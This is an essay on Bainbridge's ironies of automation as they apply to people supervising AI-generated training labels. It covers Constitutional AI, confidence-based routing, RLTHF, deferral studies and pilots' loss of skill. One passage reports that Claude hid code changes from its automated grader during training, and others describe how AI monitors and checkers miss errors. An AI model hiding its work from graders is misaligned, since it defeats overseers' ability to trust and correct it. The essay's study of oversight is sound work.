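# Ironies of Automation in the Human Supervision of AI-Generated Training Feedback

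## Bainbridge's argument and how AI systems now supply training labels

The ironies of automation are the ways in which handing a task to a machine can leave people with a harder job and less ability to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants where operators watched over automatic controls. A similar arrangement now exists in the training of AI language models. Once a language model has learned from text, its developers train it further on judgments about which of its answers are better. People used to make nearly all of these judgments, but AI systems now make many of them, and people check those judgments and decide the cases the AI cannot settle. Applied here, Bainbridge's argument implies that as the AI labeller (the system that produces the judgments) improves, more depends on the people overseeing it,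 even though they get less practice at judging.

Most of the evidence for that claim comes from pilots, doctors and paid annotators in experiments, and much less comes from the staff who supervise training at AI laboratories. For those staff, the claim is still largely an inference from how their work has changed.

### How a judgment becomes training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and styles, but not a consistent way to answer questions. In later stages, called post-training, developers train the model to behave in the ways they want.

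A central method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. In an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer names an app for the purpose, and a revised answer calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it. A paid worker who is shown two such answers marks the better one, and that mark is called a preference label.

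Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. A standard formula for paired comparisons connects scores to labels. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the reward model's probability that a person would prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the worker prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, and the penalty is largest where the reward model confidently favored the answer the worker rejected.

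From then on the reward model does the worker's job. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People read very few of those answers. Bai and colleagues used about 1.28 million prompts for this last step, roughly four times the number of comparisons used to train their main reward model. They point out that ordinary human-feedback training was already a step towards automated supervision, because the signal that trains the language model comes from another model.

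### What changes when an AI system supplies the label

Bai and colleagues went much further with Constitutional AI. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels for which answer was more harmful. They replaced those labels with a short list of principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first of the method's two phases, a model answers a prompt that people or another model wrote to provoke harmful behaviour, criticises its answer in the light of a principle, then rewrites it. The researchers ran four rounds of this for each prompt and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, that new model writes pairs of answers, and the AI labeller receives a multiple-choice question made up of the conversation, one principle and the two answers. One of the principles asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical,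 polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers took the probability that the labeller gave to each option and rescaled the pair to add up to one. If a labeller gave 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, for instance, the label would be 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. These graded labels led to much better results than all-or-nothing ones. They also indicate the labeller's confidence, which later systems use for routing, the choice of which cases the AI settles and which go to a person. Having the labeller reason in writing before it chose distorted this measure by pushing its probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, and the researchers had to limit them to between 40% and 60%.

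After labeling, training proceeds the same way whether the labels come from AI or from people. In this case the reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so even at the start AI systems supplied about 57% of the labels.

The results were good enough to explain why the method spread. Crowdworkers who talked with the finished models and compared their answers judged the models trained with AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the human labels for the rival models dated from a period when workers rewarded evasion. But this difference also exposes a weakness in the human labels,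 since the earlier workers, asked to choose the more harmless answer, had probably taught the models to be evasive without anyone intending it.

Cost also favors AI labels. The critical survey *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs a tenth as much as paying human annotators. Developers who change their minds about what they want can also rewrite a principle and generate new labels instead of commissioning another round of human work. The same survey notes that less human input leaves fewer chances to catch false statements in the model's answers.

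Anthropic still uses an extended form of this method. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can serve directly as preference labels. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that the Claude models of September and October 2026 went through substantial post-training towards the constitution's values, and lists synthetic data from other models among their training material.

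People are still involved in the process. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (December 2025) lists both human annotation and synthetic data among the company's sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which would cover labels from either source. The January post gives no figures for the split between Claude's rankings and human ones. It is therefore hard to know from outside how far AI labels have displaced human labels in a current model, and other laboratories may divide the work differently.

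### The work that stays with people

Someone has to write the principles. For the labelling phase, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 and drew one at random for each comparison, so each principle was used for more than 11,000 labels on average. They admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders rework them. The old constitution was a list of rules, while *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long document of explanations. Anthropic sought comments on it from outside experts, and it lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so even writing the principles is no longer purely human work.

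People also build gold sets, which are cases with trusted labels that developers use to test or instruct labellers. The 2022 paper shows this work growing as models improve. An earlier set of 221 comparisons had become too easy, with models picking the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly on subtle questions of harm. On the combined 438, the largest language models performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A gold set is only as good as its writers' judgment, and the researchers had to see distinctions that their best models still missed.

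Deferred cases are those that routing sends to people. Constitutional AI had none. People judged helpfulness and the AI labeller judged harmlessness, and uncertain comparisons were not passed from the AI to people. In systems that route by confidence, the AI labeller's confidence determines what is shown to the reviewer, the person who judges deferred cases or checks the AI's labels.

The last kind of work is auditing, in which someone reads a sample of the system's output and judges its quality. Bai and colleagues found this way that too much training made their models harsh towards users and led them to answer most hostile prompts with stock phrases, such as the assurance that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model had been giving such replies high scores, so the problem would not have been visible in the scores. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage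 overreaction, which seemed to help. They also found from samples that the model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, although the rewritten answers were usually less harmful anyway.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that needing fewer human labels makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed, and that may fail in ways nobody foresaw. Laboratories have since automated part of the observing as well. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for misleading behaviour. The company also reports that during some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work, so the grader needs checking too.

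### Bainbridge's paper

Bainbridge worked at University College London and published her short paper in the control-engineering journal *Automatica*. She wrote mainly about the process industries, where a plant might run automatically in normal operation and switch to manual control for start-up or when something went wrong, but she also took examples from the flight deck. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses her title, Strauch places the paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had named operator error as a cause, and managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for human operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge was among those who explained why removing them would make matters worse.

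Bainbridge begins by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". She distinguishes this from a paradox, a statement that looks absurd but may still be well founded. Engineers automate to depend less on people, but Bainbridge's central irony is that the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the human contribution may become.

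Bainbridge traces this to the designer's attitude. A designer may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate them from the system. She sees two problems with this. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. And a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks were not chosen to suit people and can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

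The tasks left to the operator are monitoring the automatic system to check that it is working correctly and, when it is not, taking over or calling a more experienced colleague to do so. Taking over requires skill in controlling the process and the knowledge to diagnose what has gone wrong, at a moment when conditions are probably abnormal. Monitoring is also hard, since the operator has to check a system that the company installed because it does the job better than they do. Calling a colleague doesn't help much, because the colleague is out of practice too.

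Perhaps the final irony, Bainbridge concludes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

### From the control room to the labelling queue

Judging deferred cases is a form of taking over, because a person has to produce the label when the automatic system cannot settle it. Auditing samples is monitoring, with the same awkward premise, since a laboratory adopts an AI labeller because it is cheaper or more consistent than people and then asks people to confirm that its labels are right. Gold sets serve both tasks. A labeller's falling score on them shows that something has gone wrong, somewhat as an alarm does in a plant, and building them takes the kind of unaided judgment (made without seeing any AI label or explanation) that an operator needs for taking over. Writing principles corresponds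 to the designer's work, and Bainbridge's remark about designers' errors applies to it with some force. A carelessly worded principle affects thousands of labels, and the harsh, formulaic models of 2022 show that a set of principles can produce behaviour its writers did not want.

The parallel with Bainbridge is weaker for designers' attitudes than for the tasks. Bai and colleagues show none of the contempt for operators that Bainbridge attributes to designers. They state that they do not aim to remove human supervision entirely, and they hope that AI help will let people concentrate on "a small amount of legible, focused, high-quality oversight". That hope is reasonable, but in Bainbridge's account the quality of an operator's work depends on having plenty of it to do.

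Laboratories also have an advantage in pace. A plant operator may have only seconds or minutes to act on a process that keeps moving, and much of Bainbridge's paper concerns what people cannot do in that time. She concedes at the end that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Reviewers of training data are closer to that situation. They can defer a case until the next day, look things up or ask a colleague, unless their employer sets a quota that leaves no time for this. Bainbridge's points about the fine timing of manual control do not apply to this work, but her account of knowledge and attention still does.

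On the other hand, a fault in a plant tends to show up sooner or later in a temperature or pressure reading. A wrong preference label looks like every other label and triggers no alarm, and the reward model learns from it.

For the argument to hold in post-training, three things have to be true there, and none of them follows from the analogy alone.

Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a task more difficult by taking away the easy parts. Sending people the cases where an AI labeller has low confidence should similarly leave them with harder cases wherever the labeller has high confidence in the cases that people find easy. But the labeller may have low confidence in cases that any adult could settle at a glance, and a queue full of those would be easy work.

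Another is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For it to matter here, reviewers would have to become worse at unaided judgment as the AI labeller takes over more of the judging. But if a laboratory cuts its reviewers in proportion to the work, those who remain may judge as many cases a day as before, and the loss would be in the number of people who can do the job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys research on how people work with AI, calls the general question open. It finds early field results consistent with a loss of unaided skill, but also much larger studies of earlier technologies that point the other way.

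The remaining condition is poor monitoring, meaning that people who check a labeller that is nearly always right miss many of its mistakes. This matters a lot because routing by confidence never shows reviewers the cases where the AI labeller is confident and wrong, so only an audit can find them. If audits worked well, a laboratory could also see its reviewers struggling with hard cases, or getting worse at them, and could hire or retrain people before the damage spread.

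## Which labels are left to people, and why they are harder

Routing leaves people with harder work only if they and the AI labeller find the same cases hard. Researchers have tested this with live participants on fact-checking and on wildlife photographs. In both tasks, people did much worse on the cases where the AI was unsure, but still better than the AI did on them. Neither task involves comparing two answers to produce a preference label. Fact-checking is fairly close to post-training work, though, because factual accuracy is one of the things labellers judge.

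### Handing over the uncertain cases

The simplest routing rule is a threshold on the AI's confidence. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used one to sort photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, about seven in ten of which show no animal. A model gives each photograph x a score m(x) between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal. Scores near either end settle the matter, and a person gets the photographs in between:

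answer(x) = the person's answer, if θ₁ ≤ m(x) ≤ θ₂; otherwise the model's answer

The researchers tried many values of θ₁ and θ₂ on photographs with known answers and chose a pair that gave high overall accuracy while sending only about 1% of photographs to a person. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it labeled itself and on 57.7% of those sent to a person. The researchers estimated that a month's images would then need about 3 hours of human work instead of about 302.

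Such a threshold mainly reflects how sure the AI is. A related family of methods, called learning to defer, also trains on records of how people answered, so that the system hands over a case when a person is more likely than the AI to be right. The AI would keep a case it finds hard if people were even more likely to get it wrong.

Both approaches assume that human accuracy is fixed, and developers usually estimate it from answers that people gave earlier, working alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe this as treating the human as a static oracle. But reviewers get tired or improve with practice, and they react to what the system shows them.

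### How RLTHF picks the pairs that people label

Routing can also rely on a signal other than the labeller's stated confidence. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for labels that do not fit with the others.

The procedure begins with a general-purpose language model, in the main runs OpenAI's GPT-4o, which labels every pair of answers from a short task description and a list of criteria. The researchers train a reward model on all of these labels and then have it score the same pairs. For each pair they compute

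Δ = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected

A large positive Δ means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the whole dataset. A Δ near zero means the reward model scores the two answers about equally. When Δ is negative, the reward model scores the other answer higher, even though it trained on this label. Suppose GPT-4o prefers a rude reply in one pair and polite replies almost everywhere else. The reward model learns to score politeness highly, so the odd pair ends up at the bottom of the ranking.

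When the pairs are ranked by Δ, their values form a falling curve with two sharp bends. Xu and colleagues treat the labels above the upper bend as probably right and those below the lower bend as suspect. A program reverses the most suspect labels without human review. If the upper bend is at Δ = 2, for example, the program reverses every label with a Δ below −2, because the reward model's scores contradict those labels about as strongly as they support the good ones. Human labelling starts at that boundary, so people get the pairs that look doubtful but not plainly wrong.

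The researchers then train a new reward model on a cleaner dataset. It contains GPT-4o's labels from the upper part of the curve, excluding a margin of doubtful ones, and the new human labels, each copied four times so that the far more numerous AI labels do not outweigh them. The new reward model produces a new ranking with different suspect labels, and people label another batch. By default, the process uses a random quarter of the data, and people label 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset, in each round. After the final round, the last reward model labels the entire dataset.

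Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (161,000 comparisons of an assistant's replies) and TL;DR (93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts). On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. When people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs instead, the gain per label was about 16 times smaller on HH-RLHF and 5 times smaller on TL;DR. Models trained on the method's labels also did better than models trained on fully human-labelled data. On HH-RLHF, they won 58.1% of comparisons with a common baseline, against 55.7% for the models trained on human labels, although another AI model judged those comparisons.

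The reward model in this method learns from GPT-4o's labels, so if GPT-4o makes the same mistake everywhere, the reward model learns the mistake and ranks those labels near the top. As a safeguard, people check pairs from the top of the ranking, but only less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues found no serious mismatches in these pairs, but they did not test the check on a labeller with a known systematic error.

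### The person who is always right

No live annotators took part in these experiments. Whenever the procedure called for a human label, the program looked one up in the existing dataset. Both datasets contain many mistaken human judgments, so the researchers had first trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the altered labels as the correct answers in all experiments.

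There is some support for this step. Models trained on the altered labels did better than models trained on the originals, by 55.7% to 51.0% on HH-RLHF and by 60.2% to 59.4% on TL;DR, so the reversals probably fixed more labels than they spoiled. But the step makes the "human" in these results partly a reward model, and a later reward model may find such labels easier to reproduce than the untidy originals. The simulated person also never makes a mistake, by definition.

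That assumption matters most for the pairs that people would label. Six per cent of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 pairs, picked because they looked doubtful. If real reviewers got one in five wrong, about 1,900 wrong labels would enter the training data, and the default setting would copy each four times. Targeting increases the influence of wrong human labels as well as correct ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the original human labels are mixed up with the hard pairs their method looks for. They suggest that a smaller workload would reduce human error, which is plausible for errors caused by fatigue, but it would do little for errors caused by the difficulty of the pairs.

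So the 6–7% is best read as the amount of human work that would be enough if people made no mistakes. Whether real people could work that accurately depends on how well they judge the cases that are hard for an AI labeller.

### What people did with 280 deferred cases

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured this with live participants. They took 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in answer to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked whether each was accurate. In a representative example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check states that nutrients such as phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters had judged every sentence, and their majority verdicts formed the gold set.

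The AI labeller was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, since replaced by much stronger models, that the researchers trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the label, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs agreed, the confidence was 61%.

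In the first round, 475 people recruited through the online platform Prolific rated all the sentences without AI help. They could research online, and each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. The AI labeller was right on 87.7% of sentences and the average person on 75.1%. Taking a majority vote among the people raised their accuracy to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which would make the fall described below steeper.)

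The researchers then combined the two, keeping the AI's label where its confidence was above 0.62 and using the human majority otherwise. This left 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement over the AI alone (p = 0.012). Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates the measured accuracy. A later round with new human ratings reached 90.3% at the same threshold, but it also used the same sentences.

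### The errors that no person sees

An accuracy of 87.7% on 1,918 sentences means the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 of these were in the 280 sentences it deferred to people, and the other 125 were in the 1,638 sentences where it was confident and no person looked. The people who judged the deferred sentences left about 80 errors, so the combined system made about 205 errors in total. About 61% of those were in sentences that no person checked.

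The same calculation for the later rounds shows what happens as reviewers improve.

| Who judged the 280 deferred sentences | Errors among them | Errors above the threshold | Share of all errors no person saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help, first round | 80 | 125 | 61% |
| People without help, after practice | 61 | 125 | 67% |
| People shown search results and quotations | 43 | 125 | 74% |

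Better reviewing reduces the errors in the left-hand column but not the 125. Even perfect reviewers would have brought the whole system to only about 93.5%. The counts come from rounded percentages and may be off by one or two.

Routing that works as intended still leaves some of the AI's errors unseen, because sending more sentences to people can lower accuracy. On the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. Replacing the AI's labels there with people's would have left about 290 errors instead of 125. Jain and colleagues found that the combined accuracy fell below the AI's own once the threshold passed about 0.74.

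The confidence score misses so many errors because it measures how often the AI gives the same answer over repeated runs. If the AI misreads a source the same way every time, or its searches keep returning the same mistaken web page, the score will be high.

Another AI could check the confident labels, but it may miss most of the errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models on feedback that models had written about 366 faulty programs, with each model judging the output of all the others. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the faulty feedback. At exactly those rates, a checker reviewing the fact-checking labels above the threshold would catch about 31 of the 125 errors, miss the other 94, and wrongly flag about 60 sound labels. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the models date from 2025 and the task is different,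 but they suggest that agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that a label is right.

### Help from the AI that gave up on the case

A laboratory can also try to make people better at the deferred cases by showing them some of the AI's work, although by construction these are the cases where the AI does worst. Jain and colleagues tested this in ten conditions, with different participants in each. One group had no help. One saw only the AI's search results, and another saw the search results with selected quotations from web pages, which the researchers called evidence. Six groups saw different mixtures of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

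Individual raters scored 67.3% on the deferred sentences without help and 73.3% with search results and evidence, the only form of help that reliably improved accuracy. They scored 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither clearly different from no help. Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's own verdict was right shows why.

| Help shown | All deferred sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
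|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did far better where the AI was right and far worse where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is a case of automation bias. Evidence without a verdict helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

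When the researchers collected more ratings with evidence and took majority votes, people reached 84.5% on the deferred sentences and the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to experience, because this round was open to people who had taken part before.

A third round drew on the same pool, whose members had by then done more fact-checking for this project and for other teams. Individuals working without help now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% on the deferred sentences, up from 67.3% in the previous round. Showing them evidence no longer made a difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the deferred sentences to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues compared rounds and did not report following individuals over time, so some weaker raters may simply have left the pool. Practice is still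 the most likely explanation, and improvement through practice is the opposite of skill decay. The improvement also undermines the static oracle, because the form of help that had suited the raters earlier no longer improved their accuracy, although routing at the same threshold still beat the AI alone.

### Why the deferred cases are harder

Some of the same items are hard for both people and AI systems. In the fact-checking study, human majority accuracy fell from 80.6% on the full set to 71.3% on the deferred sentences. Reviewers are useful on those sentences only because the AI's accuracy fell much further, from about 92% above the threshold to 60.5% below it.

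People's accuracy fell further on the wildlife photographs. Volunteers were right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs. When Bondi and colleagues gave 198 online participants 80 of the deferred ones, with no message about the AI, accuracy was 58.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which made the set harder than a typical deferred queue. Participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting those figures by the model's real accuracy on deferred photographs, 57.7%, gives about 60% for people, hardly better than the model. Part of the fall is due to the participants not being the experienced volunteers, but some photographs, such as those of an animal hidden in grass on the horizon, are hard for anyone.

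More effort does not seem to remove the difficulty. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus of an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Accuracy on the deferred sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance, although it improved modestly on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

Some of these cases also lack a clear right answer. In the fact-checking study, an opinion or recommendation counted as accurate if it was "reasonable and widely held", and two careful people can disagree about that. Raters could mark a sentence as disputed or unsupported, but the researchers counted both as inaccurate, so a rater who hesitated for good reason could be scored as wrong. The gold labels came from a majority of three people and are probably least reliable where the question is most open. The problem is likely to be worse for preference labels, since there may be no web page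 to consult. Xu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, which gives some idea of how much human preference labels conflict with one another.

Grading is also harder when people see only the outputs routed to them, because they work out their standards partly by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners who build software on language models to grade outputs and write down the criteria for a good one. The outputs were lists of well-known names that a model had picked out of tweets. The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but they had to grade to discover their criteria. Someone who hadn't thought about hashtags, for example, had to decide whether "#Nike" counted as a mention of Nike when they first saw it. Two participants began by failing any output that included a name that was not a proper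 noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant thought that the study's tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

The study was small, the sessions lasted between 45 and 75 minutes, and the participants were developers, not professional labellers. The researchers point out that the finding fits what teachers do when they revise a marking scheme after reading a few essays. If people work out what "good" means by grading ordinary answers, then routing only deferred cases to reviewers makes them form their standards from an unusual sample. Without plainly good answers for comparison, they may slowly come to accept borderline ones. The two participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns made a similar shift in under an hour.

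The DeepMind figures probably don't capture this effect, because no group in the study judged only the 280 deferred sentences, which is what reviewers in a working pipeline would do. People rated the whole set in the first and third rounds. In the first, a person whose first 28 ratings counted would have seen about four deferred sentences and two dozen easier ones to compare them with. The ten conditions and the follow-up with evidence covered only 611 sentences, but 331 of those were above the 0.62 threshold.

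Bainbridge described a related loss in the control room. Operators running a plant by hand keep in mind what she called working storage, the predictions and decisions they have already made about the plant's present state that will be useful for the next action. This takes time to build up, and she noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no working storage and must act on minimal information.

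Someone who labels answers all day builds up comparable context. They learn which mistakes the current model tends to make and where the guidelines are vague, and they remember how they settled a similar case that morning. A reviewer who receives a deferred case has less of this context, because the cases that would have supplied it went to the AI. The cases in the queue may also have nothing in common except the AI's uncertainty, so a question about tax law may follow one about a poem. The comparison is limited because a plant has one current state that changes by the minute, whereas most labels don't depend on the label before. None of the experiments described here measured how much context reviewers lose this way, so the claim about labelling remains a reasonable extension of Bainbridge's argument.

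### What happens when people know that the AI has deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested whether people judge a case differently when they know it came to them because the AI was unsure, which a static oracle would not do. Each of their 198 participants saw the 80 deferred photographs in four groups of 20: one with no message about the AI, one with a note that the AI had deferred, one with the AI's prediction, and one with both.

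The note on its own raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that participants took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and looked more carefully, but they couldn't check because they did not record how long people spent. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only its prediction scored 41.9%, worse than guessing, compared with about 50.6% under the other messages. Bondi and colleagues cautioned that the pattern might not carry over to other tasks or to people with more expertise.

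In a later study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 hospital clinicians chose treatments for written cases of patients struggling to breathe. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's mistaken predictions. In a third arrangement, the system withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician on that condition.

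The message recovered part of the lost accuracy, but it also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Every clinician in that group had ticked a box to confirm that a deferral did not reveal whether the AI believed the condition was present. They may still have taken a deferral as a hint that the condition was absent, particularly when the AI had given a definite answer about the other two conditions on the same screen. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system for withholding them was close to ideal. A real system would sometimes show a wrong prediction.

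Jabbour and colleagues studied treatment decisions, and nobody has shown that preference labels behave the same way. But AI labellers often score an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and harm, and a system could leave one score blank for a human reviewer and fill in the rest. If several reviewers took a blank harm score to mean that the answer was harmless, their mistakes would all lean the same way, and a majority vote among those reviewers would not remove them.

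## What aviation learned about pilots who mostly monitor

The raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study grew more accurate as they judged more sentences. Bainbridge, by contrast, was concerned with people who get less practice because a machine now does most of their old work. Airline pilots have worked this way for decades. On a typical flight, an autopilot moves the controls and a computer follows the planned route, while the pilots supervise both.

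Researchers have tested more than 200 airline pilots in simulators with the automation switched off. Most of these tests measured how precisely a pilot can steer by hand, a skill that labelling does not require. Only 16 pilots took the tests most relevant to reviewers, which measured whether a pilot could still keep track of a flight and work out what had gone wrong.

### What fades without use

Bainbridge discusses manual and mental skill separately. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills get worse without use, especially the sense of how hard to push and when, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect be inexperienced again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a strange response comes from a fault in the process or from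 misjudging the last adjustment.

Bainbridge's account of mental skill rests on two claims about memory. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and her example is a school subject that the reader once passed an exam in and has not thought about since. People also develop working knowledge of a process only by applying what they know and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practical exercises has little lasting effect. This worried her because the automated plants of 1983 relied on people who had once run them by hand, and she did not expect later operators to have the same skills.

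Loss of skill matters most when an operator takes over a faulty process, which may need unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but lack of practice makes them less skilled, and correcting their own mistakes keeps them busier.

### How precisely pilots fly by hand

For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. He and three colleagues published the study as a journal article in 2010. Each pilot flew a simulator with one engine shut down and without the autopilot, the automatic throttle or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. The pilot had to approach the runway in a crosswind by following the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the correct path. Low cloud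 then hid the runway, so the pilot had to abandon the landing and climb away.

All 66 pilots had passed their annual licence check immediately beforehand, but an examiner placed 22% of them in a lower band, meaning their flying was tolerable but not an example to others. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed on the band in 15.

Performance had a measurable relationship with recent practice but not with total flying hours. The pilots reported flying an average of three extended approaches by hand in the previous month, out of about 25 flights. Those who had flown more of them held a steadier airspeed on the approach. The correlation between manual approaches and variation in speed was −0.44 after allowing for total hours, which would account for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Pilots with more recent manual practice also tended to make smaller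 or fewer control movements, which fits Bainbridge's description of the experienced operator.

The result is less solid than the correlation makes it seem. Ebbatson calculated 74 measures of performance, and 12 of them were related to recent practice at the usual 5% threshold, where chance would produce about four. Those 12 did not include how closely the pilots followed the two landing beams. The correlations also cover only about 46 of the pilots. Nobody assigned pilots to hand-fly more or less often, so those who were good at it may have chosen to do it more.

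Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) avoided much of that last problem. It tested 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random, and whose practice depended largely on whether they flew short or long routes. The averages for the four groups come from a second analysis of the same pilots, *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018).

| Group | Pilots | Total flight hours | Landings in past 30 days |
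|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind, with the cloud base 270 feet above the ground. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and route type predicted a pilot's accuracy better than any other factor the researchers examined. Recent practice mattered more than total hours or years since flight school. The long-haul first officers had about twice the flight hours of their short-haul colleagues but about a seventh of the landings.

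The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times heavier. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that the type of aircraft may explain part of the gap between the groups. Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type. The two studies have different weaknesses and both point to recent practice, so together they make the link more believable than either could alone.

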